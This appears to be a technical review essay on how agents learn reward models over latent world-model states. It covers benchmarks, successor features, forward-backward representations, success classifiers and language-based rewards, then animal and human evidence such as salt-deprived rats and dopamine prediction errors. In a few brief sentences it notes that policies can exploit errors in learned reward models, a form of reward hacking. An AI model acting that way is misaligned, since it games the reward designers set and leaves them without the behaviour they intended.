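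Healthy models can show a milder version. Suppose the charging robot's dock is 10 metres down a corridor, and two plans would really take it to 6 and 7 metres. One world model predicts 7 and 8. Its squared error is 1, but the robot still picks the better plan. Another predicts 6.6 and 6.4. Its squared error is only 0.36, but the robot picks the worse one. An error that all plans share often does no harm, whereas an error in the *difference* between plans can reverse the choice. (A large enough shared error does harm too. If the first model were 4 metres out, it would place the better plan beyond the dock.)

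Min and colleagues measured these two components in four kinds of world model on four tasks. The shared error was larger in 14 of the 16 combinations. But in six of those 14, correcting only the errors in the differences between plans gave a better ranking and better top candidates than correcting only the shared error, even though it left more total error. In a separate experiment with LeWorldModel that executed the chosen actions, correcting the shared error helped more on two tasks, so there is no general rule for which to fix first. Training world models to reduce errors in the differences improved some of these measurements, but Min and colleagues could not confirm that it improved planning.

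### High reward from an unfaithful world model

An agent can also do well even when its world model predicts badly. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) tested DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel on three simple control tasks: a pendulum, a pole balanced on a cart, and Reacher. They gave each world model a starting state and 100 recorded actions, had it predict the latent states, and compared its predictions with the latent states computed from the real observations. They measured the match by *R*², so a perfect model scores 100% however far ahead it predicts.

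DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 earned high rewards despite scoring very low on this measure, sometimes when predicting only a few steps ahead. On the cart task, the predictions of all three models that learned from pictures diverged from the real motion within 30 steps (0.6 seconds). The latent states usually encoded positions accurately, but were less accurate for velocities, which a single picture doesn't show.

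Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that the policy and value function may make up for a poor world model. This could easily happen in DreamerV3, because it chooses its actions without looking ahead. The tests also used actions from a random policy, which lead to many states that a trained agent rarely visits. A world model could be wrong in those states and still be good enough in the ones its agent usually visits.

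The results also don't show that the reward heads failed. The measure covers every part of the latent state, including parts that don't affect reward, which a value-equivalent model can leave out. Testing the reward heads would require comparing predicted with true rewards along the same rollouts.

In another test, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider gave a planner the true simulator of the cart and added noise to one part at a time. Noise in the predicted transitions lowered both the reward and the prediction score. With exact transitions and noise in the encoder, the prediction score collapsed, but the reward could stay high. A low prediction score is therefore a reason to look closer at the world model, but it doesn't by itself mean that the agent will choose badly.

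### Reward models in unfamiliar domains

These studies mostly test an agent on the task it was trained for. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests how a reward model performs in a new domain. Its benchmark, RewardPrediction, contains 2,454 recorded trajectories from five text-based environments: household chores (AlfWorld), school science experiments (ScienceWorld), online shopping (WebShop), stacking blocks (BlocksWorld) and adventure games (TextWorld). At every step, a reward model receives the goal and the trajectory so far, and predicts how much progress the agent has made. No world model is involved, so any error comes from the reward model.

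The benchmark measures error by *EPIC distance*, in a simplified form:

*D* = √((1 − *ρ*)/2)

Here *ρ* is the correlation between predicted and true rewards. The distance is 0 for a perfect positive correlation, 0.707 for no correlation and 1 for a perfect negative correlation. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* introduced the original distance, which treats two reward functions as identical if they differ only in ways that never change the best policy. It also proved that the distance limits regret. But the simplified form covers only the states in the recorded trajectories, and a planner will evaluate others.

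| Reward model | AlfWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop | BlocksWorld | TextWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes steady progress | 0.532 | 0.508 | 0.535 | 0.589 | 0.536 |
| Trained on AlfWorld | 0.212 | 0.542 | 0.618 | 0.596 | 0.414 |
| Trained on all five | 0.178 | 0.283 | 0.285 | 0.489 | 0.177 |
| Large language model asked for a score | 0.366 | 0.391 | 0.374 | 0.363 | 0.115 |
| StateFactory | 0.285 | 0.288 | 0.286 | 0.427 | 0.201 |

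The model trained on AlfWorld has a distance of 0.212 on AlfWorld, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.91. On ScienceWorld its distance is 0.542, a correlation of about 0.41. A rule that ignores the text and raises its prediction at every step has a distance of 0.508 there. Across the five models trained on a single domain, the average distance roughly doubles, from 0.29 on the training domain to 0.60 on the others. (Shen and colleagues put the average increase at 138%.) The model trained on all five domains does well on all of them, but there is no unfamiliar domain left to test it on.

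**What counts as the true reward.** Several of the environments give a reward only at the end, so Shen and colleagues constructed most of the intermediate rewards. For a successful trajectory of *T* steps, they set the reward at step *t* to *t*/*T*. They also added up to three random steps at the start and end, which keep the environment's own reward. They paired each successful trajectory with a failed one, in which an agent acts at random and the reward normally stays at 0.

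The resulting rewards measure how far the agent has progressed along a particular successful route, which is not always how close it is to the goal. In one shopping example, a customer looking for sandals clicks "next page" three times, and the true reward rises from 0.14 to 0.57. Published examples from ScienceWorld seem to use the game's own uneven scores instead, where a random agent gets 0.08 for opening a door.

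The failures are also easy to recognise. For example, an agent that eats a legume when it should be unlocking a safe is not making progress. A planner has to compare plans that all look sensible, including some that fail at the last step, but the benchmark contains few if any plans like these.

**How constant rewards are scored.** A correlation is undefined if one of the two sequences never changes, and in most of the failures the true reward is always 0. Shen and colleagues say they average the distance over all trajectories, but they don't say how they score the ones with a constant reward. They can't be counting each one as 0.707, because failures make up half the data and every average on AlfWorld would then be at least 0.354. StateFactory's average is 0.285.

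One convention that roughly fits the published figures is to join each success to its matching failure and compute a single correlation for both. The steady-progress rule would then score about 0.53 to 0.55 on trajectories without random steps, and its actual score on AlfWorld is 0.532. If the figures were computed this way, a model can lower its distance a good deal just by distinguishing competent from random behaviour.

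**A reward model without reward training.** StateFactory, Shen and colleagues' alternative, has a language model turn the text into a list of objects with attributes, and do the same for the goal. It then compares the two. For each object in the goal, it looks for the object in the current state with the highest value of

(similarity of identity) × (average similarity of attributes),

and the predicted reward is the average of these values over all objects in the goal.

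Suppose the goal is a hot potato on the dining table, and the agent is holding a hot potato. The identity and temperature both match. If "in hand" and "on the dining table" have a similarity of 0.2, the reward is 1 × (1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.6. A hot pan on the table matches the goal's temperature and location, but if a pan and a potato have an identity similarity of only 0.3, the reward is 0.3 × (1 + 1)/2 = 0.3.

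The average distance in the same comparison depends heavily on the representation, as regression theory would suggest. It is 0.57 on the raw text, 0.43 on a list of relevant sentences, 0.35 on sentences grouped by object, and 0.30 on objects with separate attributes.

The comparison with the trained models is less clear-cut, because those have 1.5 billion parameters and StateFactory uses gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning model with about 20 billion. When Shen and colleagues asked gpt-oss-20b directly for a score, it averaged 0.322, and StateFactory did better at 0.297. With less reasoning, StateFactory was slightly worse than asking directly, at 0.36 against 0.324. With the smaller Qwen3-14B, StateFactory scored 0.58, worse than the 0.424 the same model averaged when asked directly and told not to reason. Much of StateFactory's ability to handle new domains therefore seems to come from the language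 model, and the structure helps only if that model is good enough to fill it in correctly.

Shen and colleagues also used StateFactory to help a language-model agent choose its actions. Success rose from 34% to 56% on AlfWorld, from 85% to 93% on BlocksWorld and from 23% to 35% on ScienceWorld. But the improved agent also had a shortlist of promising actions and a penalty for repeating itself, which the original agent lacked. To isolate the effect of the predicted rewards, one would have to keep the shortlist and the penalty and swap in a different reward model.

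## Simulated agents: adding the reward after the world has been learned

A Dreamer agent trains its world model and its reward head together, so its results don't show how hard each was to learn. Other agents first learn about their world without any reward, and only then receive a goal or some states labelled with reward. The number of labelled states they need measures how hard it is to get from latent state to reward once the agent has a representation of its world.

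### Successor features

Suppose again that the reward is a weighted sum of features, *w* · *φ*(*z*) for short. The value of a policy is then

*V*(*z*₀) = E[*w* · *φ*(*z*₀) + *γw* · *φ*(*z*₁) + *γ*²*w* · *φ*(*z*₂) + …]
= *w* · E[*φ*(*z*₀) + *γφ*(*z*₁) + *γ*²*φ*(*z*₂) + …]
= *w* · *ψ*(*z*₀).

The weights can move outside the expectation because they are the same at every step. The remaining factor, *ψ*(*z*), is the expected discounted sum of the features the agent will encounter from *z* onwards. It depends on the world and the policy but not on the reward, so the agent can learn it before receiving any reward. When the reward changes, the agent needs only a new *w*.

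The name *successor features* for *ψ* comes from *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016), which generalises an idea Peter Dayan published in 1993. Dayan's version has one feature for each state, so *ψ* lists how often the agent expects to visit each state, with later visits discounted.

Successor features obey a Bellman equation in which the features take the place of the reward:

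*ψ*(*z*) = *φ*(*z*) + *γ*E[*ψ*(*z′*)]

Any method that learns values can therefore learn *ψ*. The agent learns *ψ*, which is the harder part, from unlabelled experience, and needs labelled states only to fit the weights of a linear regression.

Suppose the charging robot now also delivers mail. One feature is 1 while current flows and the other is 1 in the mail room. A policy that turns left reaches a dock after two steps. A policy that turns right reaches the mail room after one step and a dock after four. Each stop lasts one step, and the discount is 0.9.

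| | *ψ* for charging | *ψ* for mail | Value with *w* = (1, 0) | Value with *w* = (0.2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.16 |
| Turn right | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 1.03 |

When the battery is low, only charging counts, so the robot should turn left. When mail is waiting, the weights change to (0.2, 1), so it should turn right. Without noise, two labelled states, one at a dock and one in the mail room, are enough to find the new weights.

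The new weights tell the robot how good its *old* policies are under the new reward. They don't give it a new policy, such as turning left to charge and then coming back for the mail. Barreto and colleagues partly solve this by having the agent compare all its stored policies at every step and take the action with the highest value under any of them. They prove that the result is at least as good as the best stored policy, provided the values are exact. They also limit how far it can fall short of the best possible policy, by

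2/(1 − *γ*) × (largest length of *φ*) × (distance from *w* to the nearest weights already practised).

With a discount of 0.9, features of length 1 and a distance of 0.1, the agent loses at most 2 in value, and values can reach about 10.

In one test, an agent in a simulated four-room building had to collect some kinds of object and avoid others. The reward for each kind changed every 20,000 steps, 250 times in all. Agents with successor features earned on average more than twice as much reward as an agent that reused its old policies but had no successor features.

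### Preparing for every reward at once

An agent could also practise for a large number of random weights in advance. A single network then holds a policy for every *w*, with its successor features, and the agent looks up the right policy once it knows the reward. This is one form of *zero-shot reinforcement learning*. Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2022), in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, define the goal as producing a good policy immediately for any reward, after a phase without rewards and with no further learning or planning. (On a looser definition, an agent may also plan with a general world model once it knows the reward. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) counts such agents as a second family.)

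Successor features require somebody to choose *φ*, or a separate method to learn it. *Forward-backward representations*, which Touati and Ollivier introduced in 2021, do without that choice. They start from Dayan's table of visits. Let *M*(*z*, *z′*) be the expected discounted number of visits to *z′* by an agent that starts at *z*. The value of *z* is the sum of *M*(*z*, *z′*)*r*(*z′*) over all states *z′*. The table is far too large to store, so two networks approximate it by

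*M*(*z*, *z′*) ≈ *F*(*z*) · *B*(*z′*) *ρ*(*z′*),

where *F* and *B* each output a vector of, say, 50 numbers and *ρ*(*z′*) is the share of the data at *z′*. Substituting this into the value gives

*V*(*z*) ≈ *F*(*z*) · Σ *ρ*(*z′*)*B*(*z′*)*r*(*z′*) = *F*(*z*) · *w*.

So *F* serves as the successor features, and *w* is the average of reward times *B* over the labelled states. *F* also depends on the first action and on *w*, since each *w* has its own policy. The thesis *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes *F* as a summary of the expected future from a state and *B* as a summary of the possible routes to it.

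Touati and colleagues compared this method with successor features built on ten kinds of *φ*. The tasks included reaching goals in a maze and making simulated figures walk, run, jump or flip. All agents learned from the same recorded, reward-free data. Each then received 10,000 states labelled with their reward, except in the maze, where it received only the goal. The researchers compared the results with those of TD3, a standard algorithm, which learned each task separately from the same data with the rewards added.

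Forward-backward representations reached 81% of TD3's score on average, and 85% on data from one exploration method. The best successor features reached 74%. These used *Laplacian* features, which change slowly along the agent's path but differ between distant places. Most other features, including those learned through image-style compression or by predicting the next state, did well on some tasks and badly on others.

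The charging robot would collect 10,000 labels in 17 minutes. That is plenty for a linear reward with 50 weights, so a shortage of labels probably explains little of the missing 19%. The rest must come mostly from rewards that don't fit the features and from policies that the agent learned imperfectly. The worlds were also small and had no randomness.

*Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models* (Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of labels by letting the agent choose where to get them. (A *behaviour foundation model* is a trained agent of this zero-shot kind.) The agent keeps a range of weights compatible with the rewards received so far and acts on the most promising. On standard control tasks, it identified the reward within a handful of episodes and eventually matched or beat the usual method, which had far more labels. But every step of an episode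 supplies a label, so if an episode lasts 1,000 steps, as in Dreamer's control tasks, a handful of episodes still means several thousand labels.

### When the reward does not fit the features

The maze shows that a good latent state can be a bad set of features. The state is already just two coordinates, *x* and *y*, so a compressing network can't improve on it. But a weighted sum of *x* and *y* rises steadily in one direction, so it can't peak at a goal in the middle of the maze. None of the agents with features of this type learned to reach the goals.

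With better features, an agent may need only a few. Touati and colleagues give the example of a ring of *n* places where the agent can step left or right. The sine and cosine of its position on the ring are enough for it to reach any place by the best route. Suppose there are 100 places and one has a dock that gives a reward of 1. Least squares on these two features predicts only 0.02 at the dock, nearly as much at the places beside it, and −0.02 on the far side. The prediction is very inaccurate, but it is highest at the dock and falls off evenly on both sides, so the agent takes the shortest way there.

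*Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tu, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound that explains this. The return an agent loses is at most its largest reward error times the total difference between its discounted visits and those of the best policy. If either factor is zero, the agent loses nothing. On the ring, the reward error is large, but the agent's visits match those of the best policy.

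Least squares minimises only the error in predicted reward, so an agent that uses the result can visit very bad places or avoid very good ones. Suppose a robot with a solar panel has a single feature, +1 in bright places and −1 in dark ones. It has labels for 98 bright places with a reward of 0.1 each and for one dock in a dark corner with a reward of 1. The best-fitting weight is 0.089, which predicts 0.089 for the bright places and −0.089 for the dock. The total error is small because the predictions for the 98 bright places are almost right, but the robot will avoid the dock, which is the best place in the building.

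Tu and colleagues therefore start from the least-squares weights and adjust them to push the predictions for high-reward states above those for low-reward states, with a penalty for moving too far from the original predictions. They observed that a better ranking leads to better behaviour, but did not prove it. On a set of navigation and manipulation tasks, the adjustment improved average success for all five kinds of features they tried, though results varied by task. With forward-backward features, success rose from 77.5% to 88.8% in one maze and fell from 51.5% to 45.7% in another. The adjustment also improved performance on 42 of 45 simulated humanoid tasks with frequent rewards. The features, policies and labels stayed the same throughout, so the standard way of getting weights from labels had left some of the agent's knowledge unused.

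### Success classifiers for robots

Robot researchers often compute the reward with a small neural network instead of a weighted sum. *Dream to Remember* (Tharwat, Nematollahi and colleagues, 2026) improves a robot's policy inside a world model trained on undirected play. The reward comes from a *success classifier*, which takes the world model's latent state of 2,048 numbers and predicts whether the task is complete. The classifier is small compared with the rest of the system, but its first layer alone has about two million weights.

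The labels come from demonstrations. States after the task is complete are positive examples, and a sample of the other states are negative ones. Labelling a demonstration therefore only requires marking when the task was completed. For a real robot arm, the team used 100 demonstrations per task. During imagined practice, the robot gets a reward of 1 whenever the classifier predicts success.

In simulation, this raised average success on eight tasks from 63.7% to 79.8% when the robot practised each task separately. The real arm had succeeded about half the time on three tasks, and its success rates rose by 40, 20 and 30 percentage points, although all the practice was imagined. Those figures are rough because the arm attempted each task only 20 times, but they are still good evidence that a classifier trained on real latent states can be accurate enough on imagined ones, at least near the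 demonstrated behaviour. Tharwat and colleagues kept the robot near that behaviour by penalising actions unlike those of the original policy, because they expected the robot to exploit errors otherwise.

For a second set of tasks, they used A2World, a ready-made world model that had not been trained on those tasks. To test it, they trained one policy to imitate real demonstrations and another to imitate A2World's generated versions of the same demonstrations. The policy trained on real demonstrations succeeded 74.9% of the time, and the other succeeded 19.6% of the time. So they did not train a reward model on A2World's latent states, and the robot learned these tasks in the simulator with the benchmark's own success signal. Even a perfect classifier would not have helped, because it would correctly recognise success in generated states that the robot's actions would not produce in reality.

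### Distance to a goal

An agent that knows its goal state may not need reward labels. It can score a state by its squared latent distance to the goal, as the planner in TwoRoom did. Shen and colleagues define their ideal reward similarly, as 1 minus the distance.

If *g* is the latent state of the goal, multiplying out the square gives

−‖*z* − *g*‖² = 2*g* · *z* − ‖*z*‖² − ‖*g*‖².

This is a linear reward model whose features are the latent state and its squared length. The goal fixes all the weights, so none of them have to be learned from rewards, but the designer has to assume that every direction in the latent space matters equally. Suppose the goal picture shows the dock with the lights on, and switching them off moves the latent state by 3 units. The squared distance to the goal is then 9 when the robot is at the dock in the dark, but only 4 when the lights are on and the robot stands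 away from the dock, 2 units from the goal in latent space. The robot therefore prefers to stand there without charging.

Latent distance also ignores walls, which contributed to the failures in TwoRoom. Forward-backward representations provide a measure of distance that accounts for walls. To reach a goal *g*, the agent sets *w* = *B*(*g*), and *F*(*z*) · *B*(*g*) estimates how soon and how often it will get there. A dock behind a wall scores low because the agent needs many steps to reach it. Touati and colleagues used this method in their maze with 20 goals and no reward labels.

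Even with a good distance measure, a single goal state can't express rewards such as "any working dock", "as much current as possible" or "stay off the stairs".

### Describing the goal in words

Language can express such things more easily. *Translating Latent State World Model Representations into Natural Language* (Barker and Leonetti, 2026) presents Somniloquy, which extends DreamerV3 with a small language model that translates a sequence of latent states into a description of what happens in it. To train the agent for a goal such as "go to the red key", Somniloquy translates each imagined rollout step by step and gives a reward of 1 at the first step where the description contains the goal.

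The translator has to learn from correct descriptions, so Barker and Leonetti wrote a rule-based *narrator* that generates them from the simulator's true state. They let an agent move at random for 50,000 steps in a small grid world, trained the world model and translator on that experience, and froze both. They then trained policies for four goals, each a different object, entirely in imagination. For comparison, they trained an ordinary reward head for each goal on the same experience, labelled with the true reward.

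All the policies reached their goals in every test after 100 updates, including those from a cruder version of Somniloquy that rewarded only the last state of a rollout and had worse training curves. The task was evidently too easy to separate the methods by their final success. The layout of the grid world never changed, and Barker and Leonetti did not test goals or places that were new to the translator.

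Matching by substring works only because Barker and Leonetti control the narrator. Otherwise, a description such as "I did not go to the red key" would match the goal "go to the red key". They suggest that a language model could judge the match instead, but this would add another learned component whose errors a policy could exploit.

### Do these methods avoid the problem?

Agents that first learn about the world without reward still need a reward model that generalises. Little work remains after that learning, because a short calculation or a single goal is enough, but *w* · *φ*(*z*) is itself a reward model. It assigns a number to every state, including those without a label. The methods differ in what makes that number right.

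| Method | Chosen or learned before the reward is known | Supplied afterwards | Rewards it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successor features | The features *φ* | Labelled states | Those far from any weighted sum of *φ* |
| Forward-backward | The inputs and size of *B* | Labelled states or a goal | Those that depend on anything *B* leaves out |
| Success classifier | The latent state | Demonstrations with the moment of success | Those that depend on details missing from the latent state |
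| Goal distance | The measure of distance | One goal state | Those that no single goal describes |
| Somniloquy | The narrator's vocabulary | A sentence | Those the narrator never mentions |

Somniloquy doesn't save labels, because its narrator describes all the random experience in advance. Each description states which objects the agent reached, so the translator is much like a set of reward heads, one for each sentence the narrator can produce. The advantage is that one round of labelling serves many goals.

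Barreto and colleagues write that assuming the reward is linear in the features is not restrictive, because the features can be anything, including the reward itself. In one of their experiments, a robot arm practised reaching four targets and then did well on eight it had never practised. Its features were the distances to all 12 targets, so the designers had put the later rewards into the features before training began.

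Learning features only from how the world behaves does not fully avoid such choices. *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025) points out that nobody knows the later tasks during training, so the designer has to assume some distribution over them. It adds that even pure noise will do, because the world's dynamics still lead to informative features. But these features suit some rewards much better than others. The sine and cosine on the ring are features of this type, and they work for a single dock anywhere. Suppose, however, that the dock at place 10 gives a reward of 1 and a faulty one at place 11 gives −1. Fitted to the whole ring, the same two features predict the highest reward around places 85 and 86, a quarter of the way round from the docks, so the robot would go there and find no reward. A hundred features could represent every possible reward on the ring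 exactly, but then the robot would need a label for each of the hundred places.

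## Animals and people: valuing what has never been tried

An animal faces the same problem as the charging robot, but with food, water and pain in place of electric current. In Millidge's account of the brain, the cortex holds the world model and older structures supply reward through a few channels. Researchers can't inspect a rat's reward head as they can a Dreamer agent's, so they put animals in situations where relying on stored values from the past would lead to the wrong choice, and watch what they do.

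### What is known about the wiring

The hypothalamus, at the base of the brain, registers needs such as hunger and fatigue. In *Where does value come from?*, Juechems and Summerfield describe how it passes these signals to neurons that respond to reward, including midbrain neurons that release the chemical messenger dopamine. "A few channels" is a fair description of this anatomy, because the brain has relatively few dopamine neurons, though a single one can reach about a cubic millimetre of the striatum, a structure under the cortex that helps to select actions. There is also good evidence that the frontal cortex takes part in choices that require a model of the world.

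Other parts of this account are proposals, including Millidge's premise that the cortex learns its model by predicting sensory input. One reader objected that an animal's inborn interests determine what it learns about, since babies stare at faces from their first week. Millidge replied that such biases speed up learning, but that a purely predictive learner would discover faces without them.

Millidge and Byrnes also describe the system differently. Millidge has called the dopamine areas reward models, and Byrnes asked why they aren't simply the true reward. Byrnes treats the whole brain as one model-based agent, whereas Millidge thinks that the basal ganglia, which include the striatum, learn values without planning, and that the prefrontal cortex acquires planning as a skill.

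Juechems and Summerfield raise the more basic difficulty that an animal receives only sensations from its environment, whereas an agent playing a video game also receives points. The taste of an apple is an observation like any other, and the animal's brain has to turn it into a reward. An animal's true reward is therefore what its brain's built-in circuits compute when something actually happens to it.

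### Making a food unpleasant

The standard test is *outcome devaluation*. A rat learns to press a lever for food. Away from the lever, the experimenter gives it the same food followed by a drug that causes nausea, until the rat no longer wants the food. The rat then returns to the lever, which now delivers nothing.

If the rat had stored only a value for pressing, it would press as much as before, because pressing has never led to nausea. But rats in this position usually press less than rats whose food is still good. They must be combining two facts they learned separately: pressing brings this food, and this food is now bad. After very long training, rats often keep pressing anyway, as one would expect if a stored value now controlled their pressing.

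Devaluation experiments show that an animal can separate what an action leads to from how good the outcome is, as an agent with a world model and a reward model does. But they are a weak test of generalisation, because the rat has already had a bad experience with the food. A table that stored one value per food would pass the test as soon as the value for that food changed. Juechems and Summerfield point out that researchers in this area have mostly studied how animals learn the structure of a task, and have explained little about how the food loses its value.

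### Rats that suddenly want salt

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested animals that had no experience of the new value. They taught 12 rats about three metal levers that slid into the cage. One lever signalled a squirt of salt solution, three times as salty as seawater, into the rat's mouth through an implanted tube. Another signalled sugar water, and the third signalled nothing.

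After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall. The rats approached the sugar lever and nibbled it.

Robinson and Berridge then injected the rats with two drugs that create a strong appetite for sodium. This bodily state was new to the rats, because laboratory animals almost never run short of sodium (*A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, 2009). The next day the rats saw the levers again, but no solution followed. Robinson and Berridge counted how often each rat approached, sniffed or nibbled a lever, and subtracted how often it avoided the lever.

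The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared. They sniffed it, nibbled it and pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the sugar lever did not change and they still ignored the third lever, so the drugs had not simply made them more active or more attracted to levers in general.

Later that day the rats received the salt itself, and their tongue movements showed that they now liked it. Their interest in the lever did not increase further, so they had already valued it about as highly as they would after tasting the salt. Several days later, when their sodium was back to normal, the lever partly repelled them again, although they had not tasted the strong solution since.

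The rat first avoided the lever and later approached it, though the lever still predicted salt and the salt was just as strong. Only the rat's body had changed, so the true reward must depend on the body as well as on the outside world. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018) calls this general effect *alliesthesia*. For example, food is more rewarding to a hungry animal, and warmth to a cold one.

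One can write the true reward as *R*(*w*, *b*), where *w* is the state of the outside world and *b* is the state of the body. Juechems and Summerfield consider counting the body as part of the environment, which would make a separate *b* unnecessary. They find this hard to defend once moods and convictions also affect reward, as when a committed vegetarian looks at a hamburger.

A reward model needs *b* as an input too, but that would not have been enough for these rats. They had only tasted strong salt when their bodies had plenty of sodium, and it was unpleasant every time. A regression fitted to those examples would have had no basis for predicting that salt becomes pleasant when sodium runs low. That knowledge must have come from something built into the rat.

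### Where the new value came from

Robinson and Berridge explain the switch by *incentive salience*, the pull that a cue exerts at a given moment. In their formula, the pull of a cue *s* is

*Ṽ*(*s*) = (*r* + log *κ*) + *γV*(*s′*),

where *r* is the learned worth of what the cue announces, *V*(*s′*) is the value of what follows, and *κ* depends on the present state of the body and brain. In the state in which the animal learned, *κ* is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the learned worth stands. Suppose *r* is −2 and nothing of value follows. The cue becomes attractive once *κ* exceeds about 7.4.

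But if *κ* acted on every cue alike, it would have made the third lever even more attractive than the salt lever, because the third lever started from 0. The rats ignored the third lever, so the boost must apply only to cues for salt, and the rats must have remembered that the salt lever signalled *saltiness* and not just something nasty. Robinson and Berridge draw the same conclusion about memory. They think the rats used a model of the coming sensation, and the brain worked out its value afresh.

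*Homeostatic reinforcement learning* specifies how the body could determine the value. It defines reward as the reduction in the distance between the body's state and its set point. Suppose the set point for sodium is 10 units and a squirt of salt adds 3. A rat already at 10 moves to 13, which is 3 units from the set point, and gets a reward of −3. A rat at 5 moves to 8, which reduces its distance from 5 to 2, and gets a reward of +3. The sign of the reward changes without any learning, and the formula also applies to bodily states the rat has never been in.

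*Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) applies this idea to sodium. An animal has to use the taste of salt as a proxy for salt's later effect on the body, because it tastes the salt long before the salt reaches its blood.

When an animal has several needs, its distance from the set point also determines which need matters most. An animal that is 1 unit short of food and 3 units short of water is at a distance of √10, or about 3.16. One unit of food reduces the distance to 3, a reward of 0.16, while one unit of water reduces it to 2.24, a reward of 0.93. Juechems and Summerfield suggest that people form similar set points for money, health or moral worth, but that is a much bolder claim than the one about sodium.

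Byrnes sees the salt experiment as a problem for ordinary model-based learning. The rats behaved as though their planner could run the true reward function on a hypothetical taste of salt. He doubts that the cortex can do this in general, because that function involves millions of pain receptors, hormones and whole brain systems. He proposes instead that the built-in circuits respond to what the animal is thinking about. When the lever brings saltiness to mind, those circuits react to the thought much as they would to the taste.

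One of Robinson and Berridge's observations fits this proposal. Over 80% of the rats made the tongue and paw movements of an animal enjoying a taste while they looked at the salt lever, before they had tasted any salt that day.

If Byrnes is right, the case for a learned reward model has an exception. The narrower version of the argument, which is also his, assumed that an agent cannot query its true reward function about things it only imagines. An animal seems able to do this for sensations that evolution has provided for, such as saltiness. But no inborn circuit evaluates a lever, a banknote or a railway timetable, so the animal still has to learn which sensation each of those leads to.

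The switch does not happen in every test. Robinson and Berridge mention earlier experiments in which newly sodium-deprived rats did not work for salt until they had tasted it again. In others they did work for it. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* (2020) cites evidence that rats increase their responding for salt even in their first deprivation. Robinson and Berridge suggest that the switch depends on a distinctive cue for salt, to which the new value can attach. If so, the inborn circuits may act on cues in front of the animal more readily than on plans.

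To see which brain areas were involved, Robinson and Berridge measured Fos, a protein that neurons make after strong activity, in another 21 rats. Fos rose most when rats lacking sodium encountered the salt lever, especially in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum. It also rose more than fourfold in the midbrain area that contains dopamine neurons. But the rats were split among four conditions, so each group was small, and the reported increase in the orbitofrontal cortex, behind the eyes, was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.11). The Fos measurements also cannot establish where the brain computed the new value.

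### Foods that nobody had tasted

People often have to judge experiences that evolution did not prepare them for, such as a strange dish on a menu. Researchers in London and Oxford studied how people do this by inventing 13 dishes, each made from two familiar foods that people do not normally eat together. They included tea-flavoured jelly, onion with mints, pesto with Nutella, and a smoothie of avocado and raspberry. Nineteen volunteers saw the dishes but were not allowed to taste or smell them.

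The volunteers chose between pairs of dishes in a brain scanner, then bid for the dishes in an auction that measured how much they wanted each one. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, rose with the value of the dish they chose. This area also tracks value when people choose between familiar things.

The main part of the study examined how the brain represents a dish the person has never tasted. A scanner cannot record single neurons, so the study used the fact that neurons usually respond less when they have just responded to something similar. If imagining tea jelly uses the neurons for tea, the response to tea jelly should be weaker straight after tea than straight after avocado. The volunteers saw only abstract shapes that they had learned to associate with each food, so a visual resemblance between the foods could not produce the effect.

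The response was indeed weaker in both the medial prefrontal cortex and the hippocampus, which is essential for memories of events. In the prefrontal cortex, tea had also begun to weaken the response to jelly. One would expect this if the volunteers had recalled both memories together.

Both effects were smaller in a second group of 19 people who had tasted each dish once, although one of the comparisons narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.053). In the first group, the reuse of the neurons that represent the ingredients also faded after the first third of the session, even though nobody had eaten anything. It seems that once the volunteers had imagined a dish often enough, they no longer had to assemble it from its ingredients.

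The experiment is good evidence that people can build a representation of an untried reward from separate memories. *Medial and orbital frontal cortex in decision making and flexible behavior* (2022), a review, also describes the front of the medial frontal cortex as holding representations of such simulated experiences. The experiment is much weaker evidence about how the value itself arises. The researchers had asked people to imagine the foods vividly, so people may have reused memories to imagine the foods rather than to value them. A brain scan also cannot show that an area is necessary for a choice.

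The study also doesn't show that the predictions were correct. It is encouraging that the tasters did not value the dishes significantly differently from the people who had only seen them. But a comparison between groups of 19 can miss a sizeable difference, and similar averages don't mean that each person predicted their own taste well. The dishes also combined things the volunteers knew, and each person's imagination task used only ingredients they liked, so the study didn't test a taste unlike anything they had eaten.

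The involvement of the hippocampus also suggests an alternative to a learned function. The brain might keep individual memories and combine the relevant ones when a choice comes up, much as nearest-neighbour regression averages the values of the most similar recorded states. The brain would still have to generalise, but at the moment of choice instead of during learning.

### Dopamine as a prediction error

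The most influential theory of how the brain learns values concerns dopamine. It holds that brief changes in the activity of dopamine neurons signal a *reward prediction error*, the difference between what an animal receives and what it expected:

*δ* = *r* + *γV*(*z′*) − *V*(*z*)

The brain then moves *V*(*z*) by a fraction of *δ*, as in the standard method for learning values. The value of the next state counts as part of what the animal receives, so a sign that more reward is coming than expected also produces a positive error.

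Suppose a monkey hears a tone and then gets juice worth 1, with no discounting. At first the monkey doesn't expect the juice, so the error is 1 when it arrives. Once the monkey has learned what the tone means, the tone raises the value from 0 to 1 and produces an error of 1. The juice now produces an error of 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. If the juice doesn't come, the error is −1. Dopamine neurons show this pattern in many species and settings.

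The prediction error trains a value function rather than a model of immediate reward, so it supports the broader version of Millidge's claim, that *some* learned function must map latent states to value. If value is a weighted sum of features, each error changes the weights of the features present, which changes the value of every state that shares those features, including states the animal has never been in.

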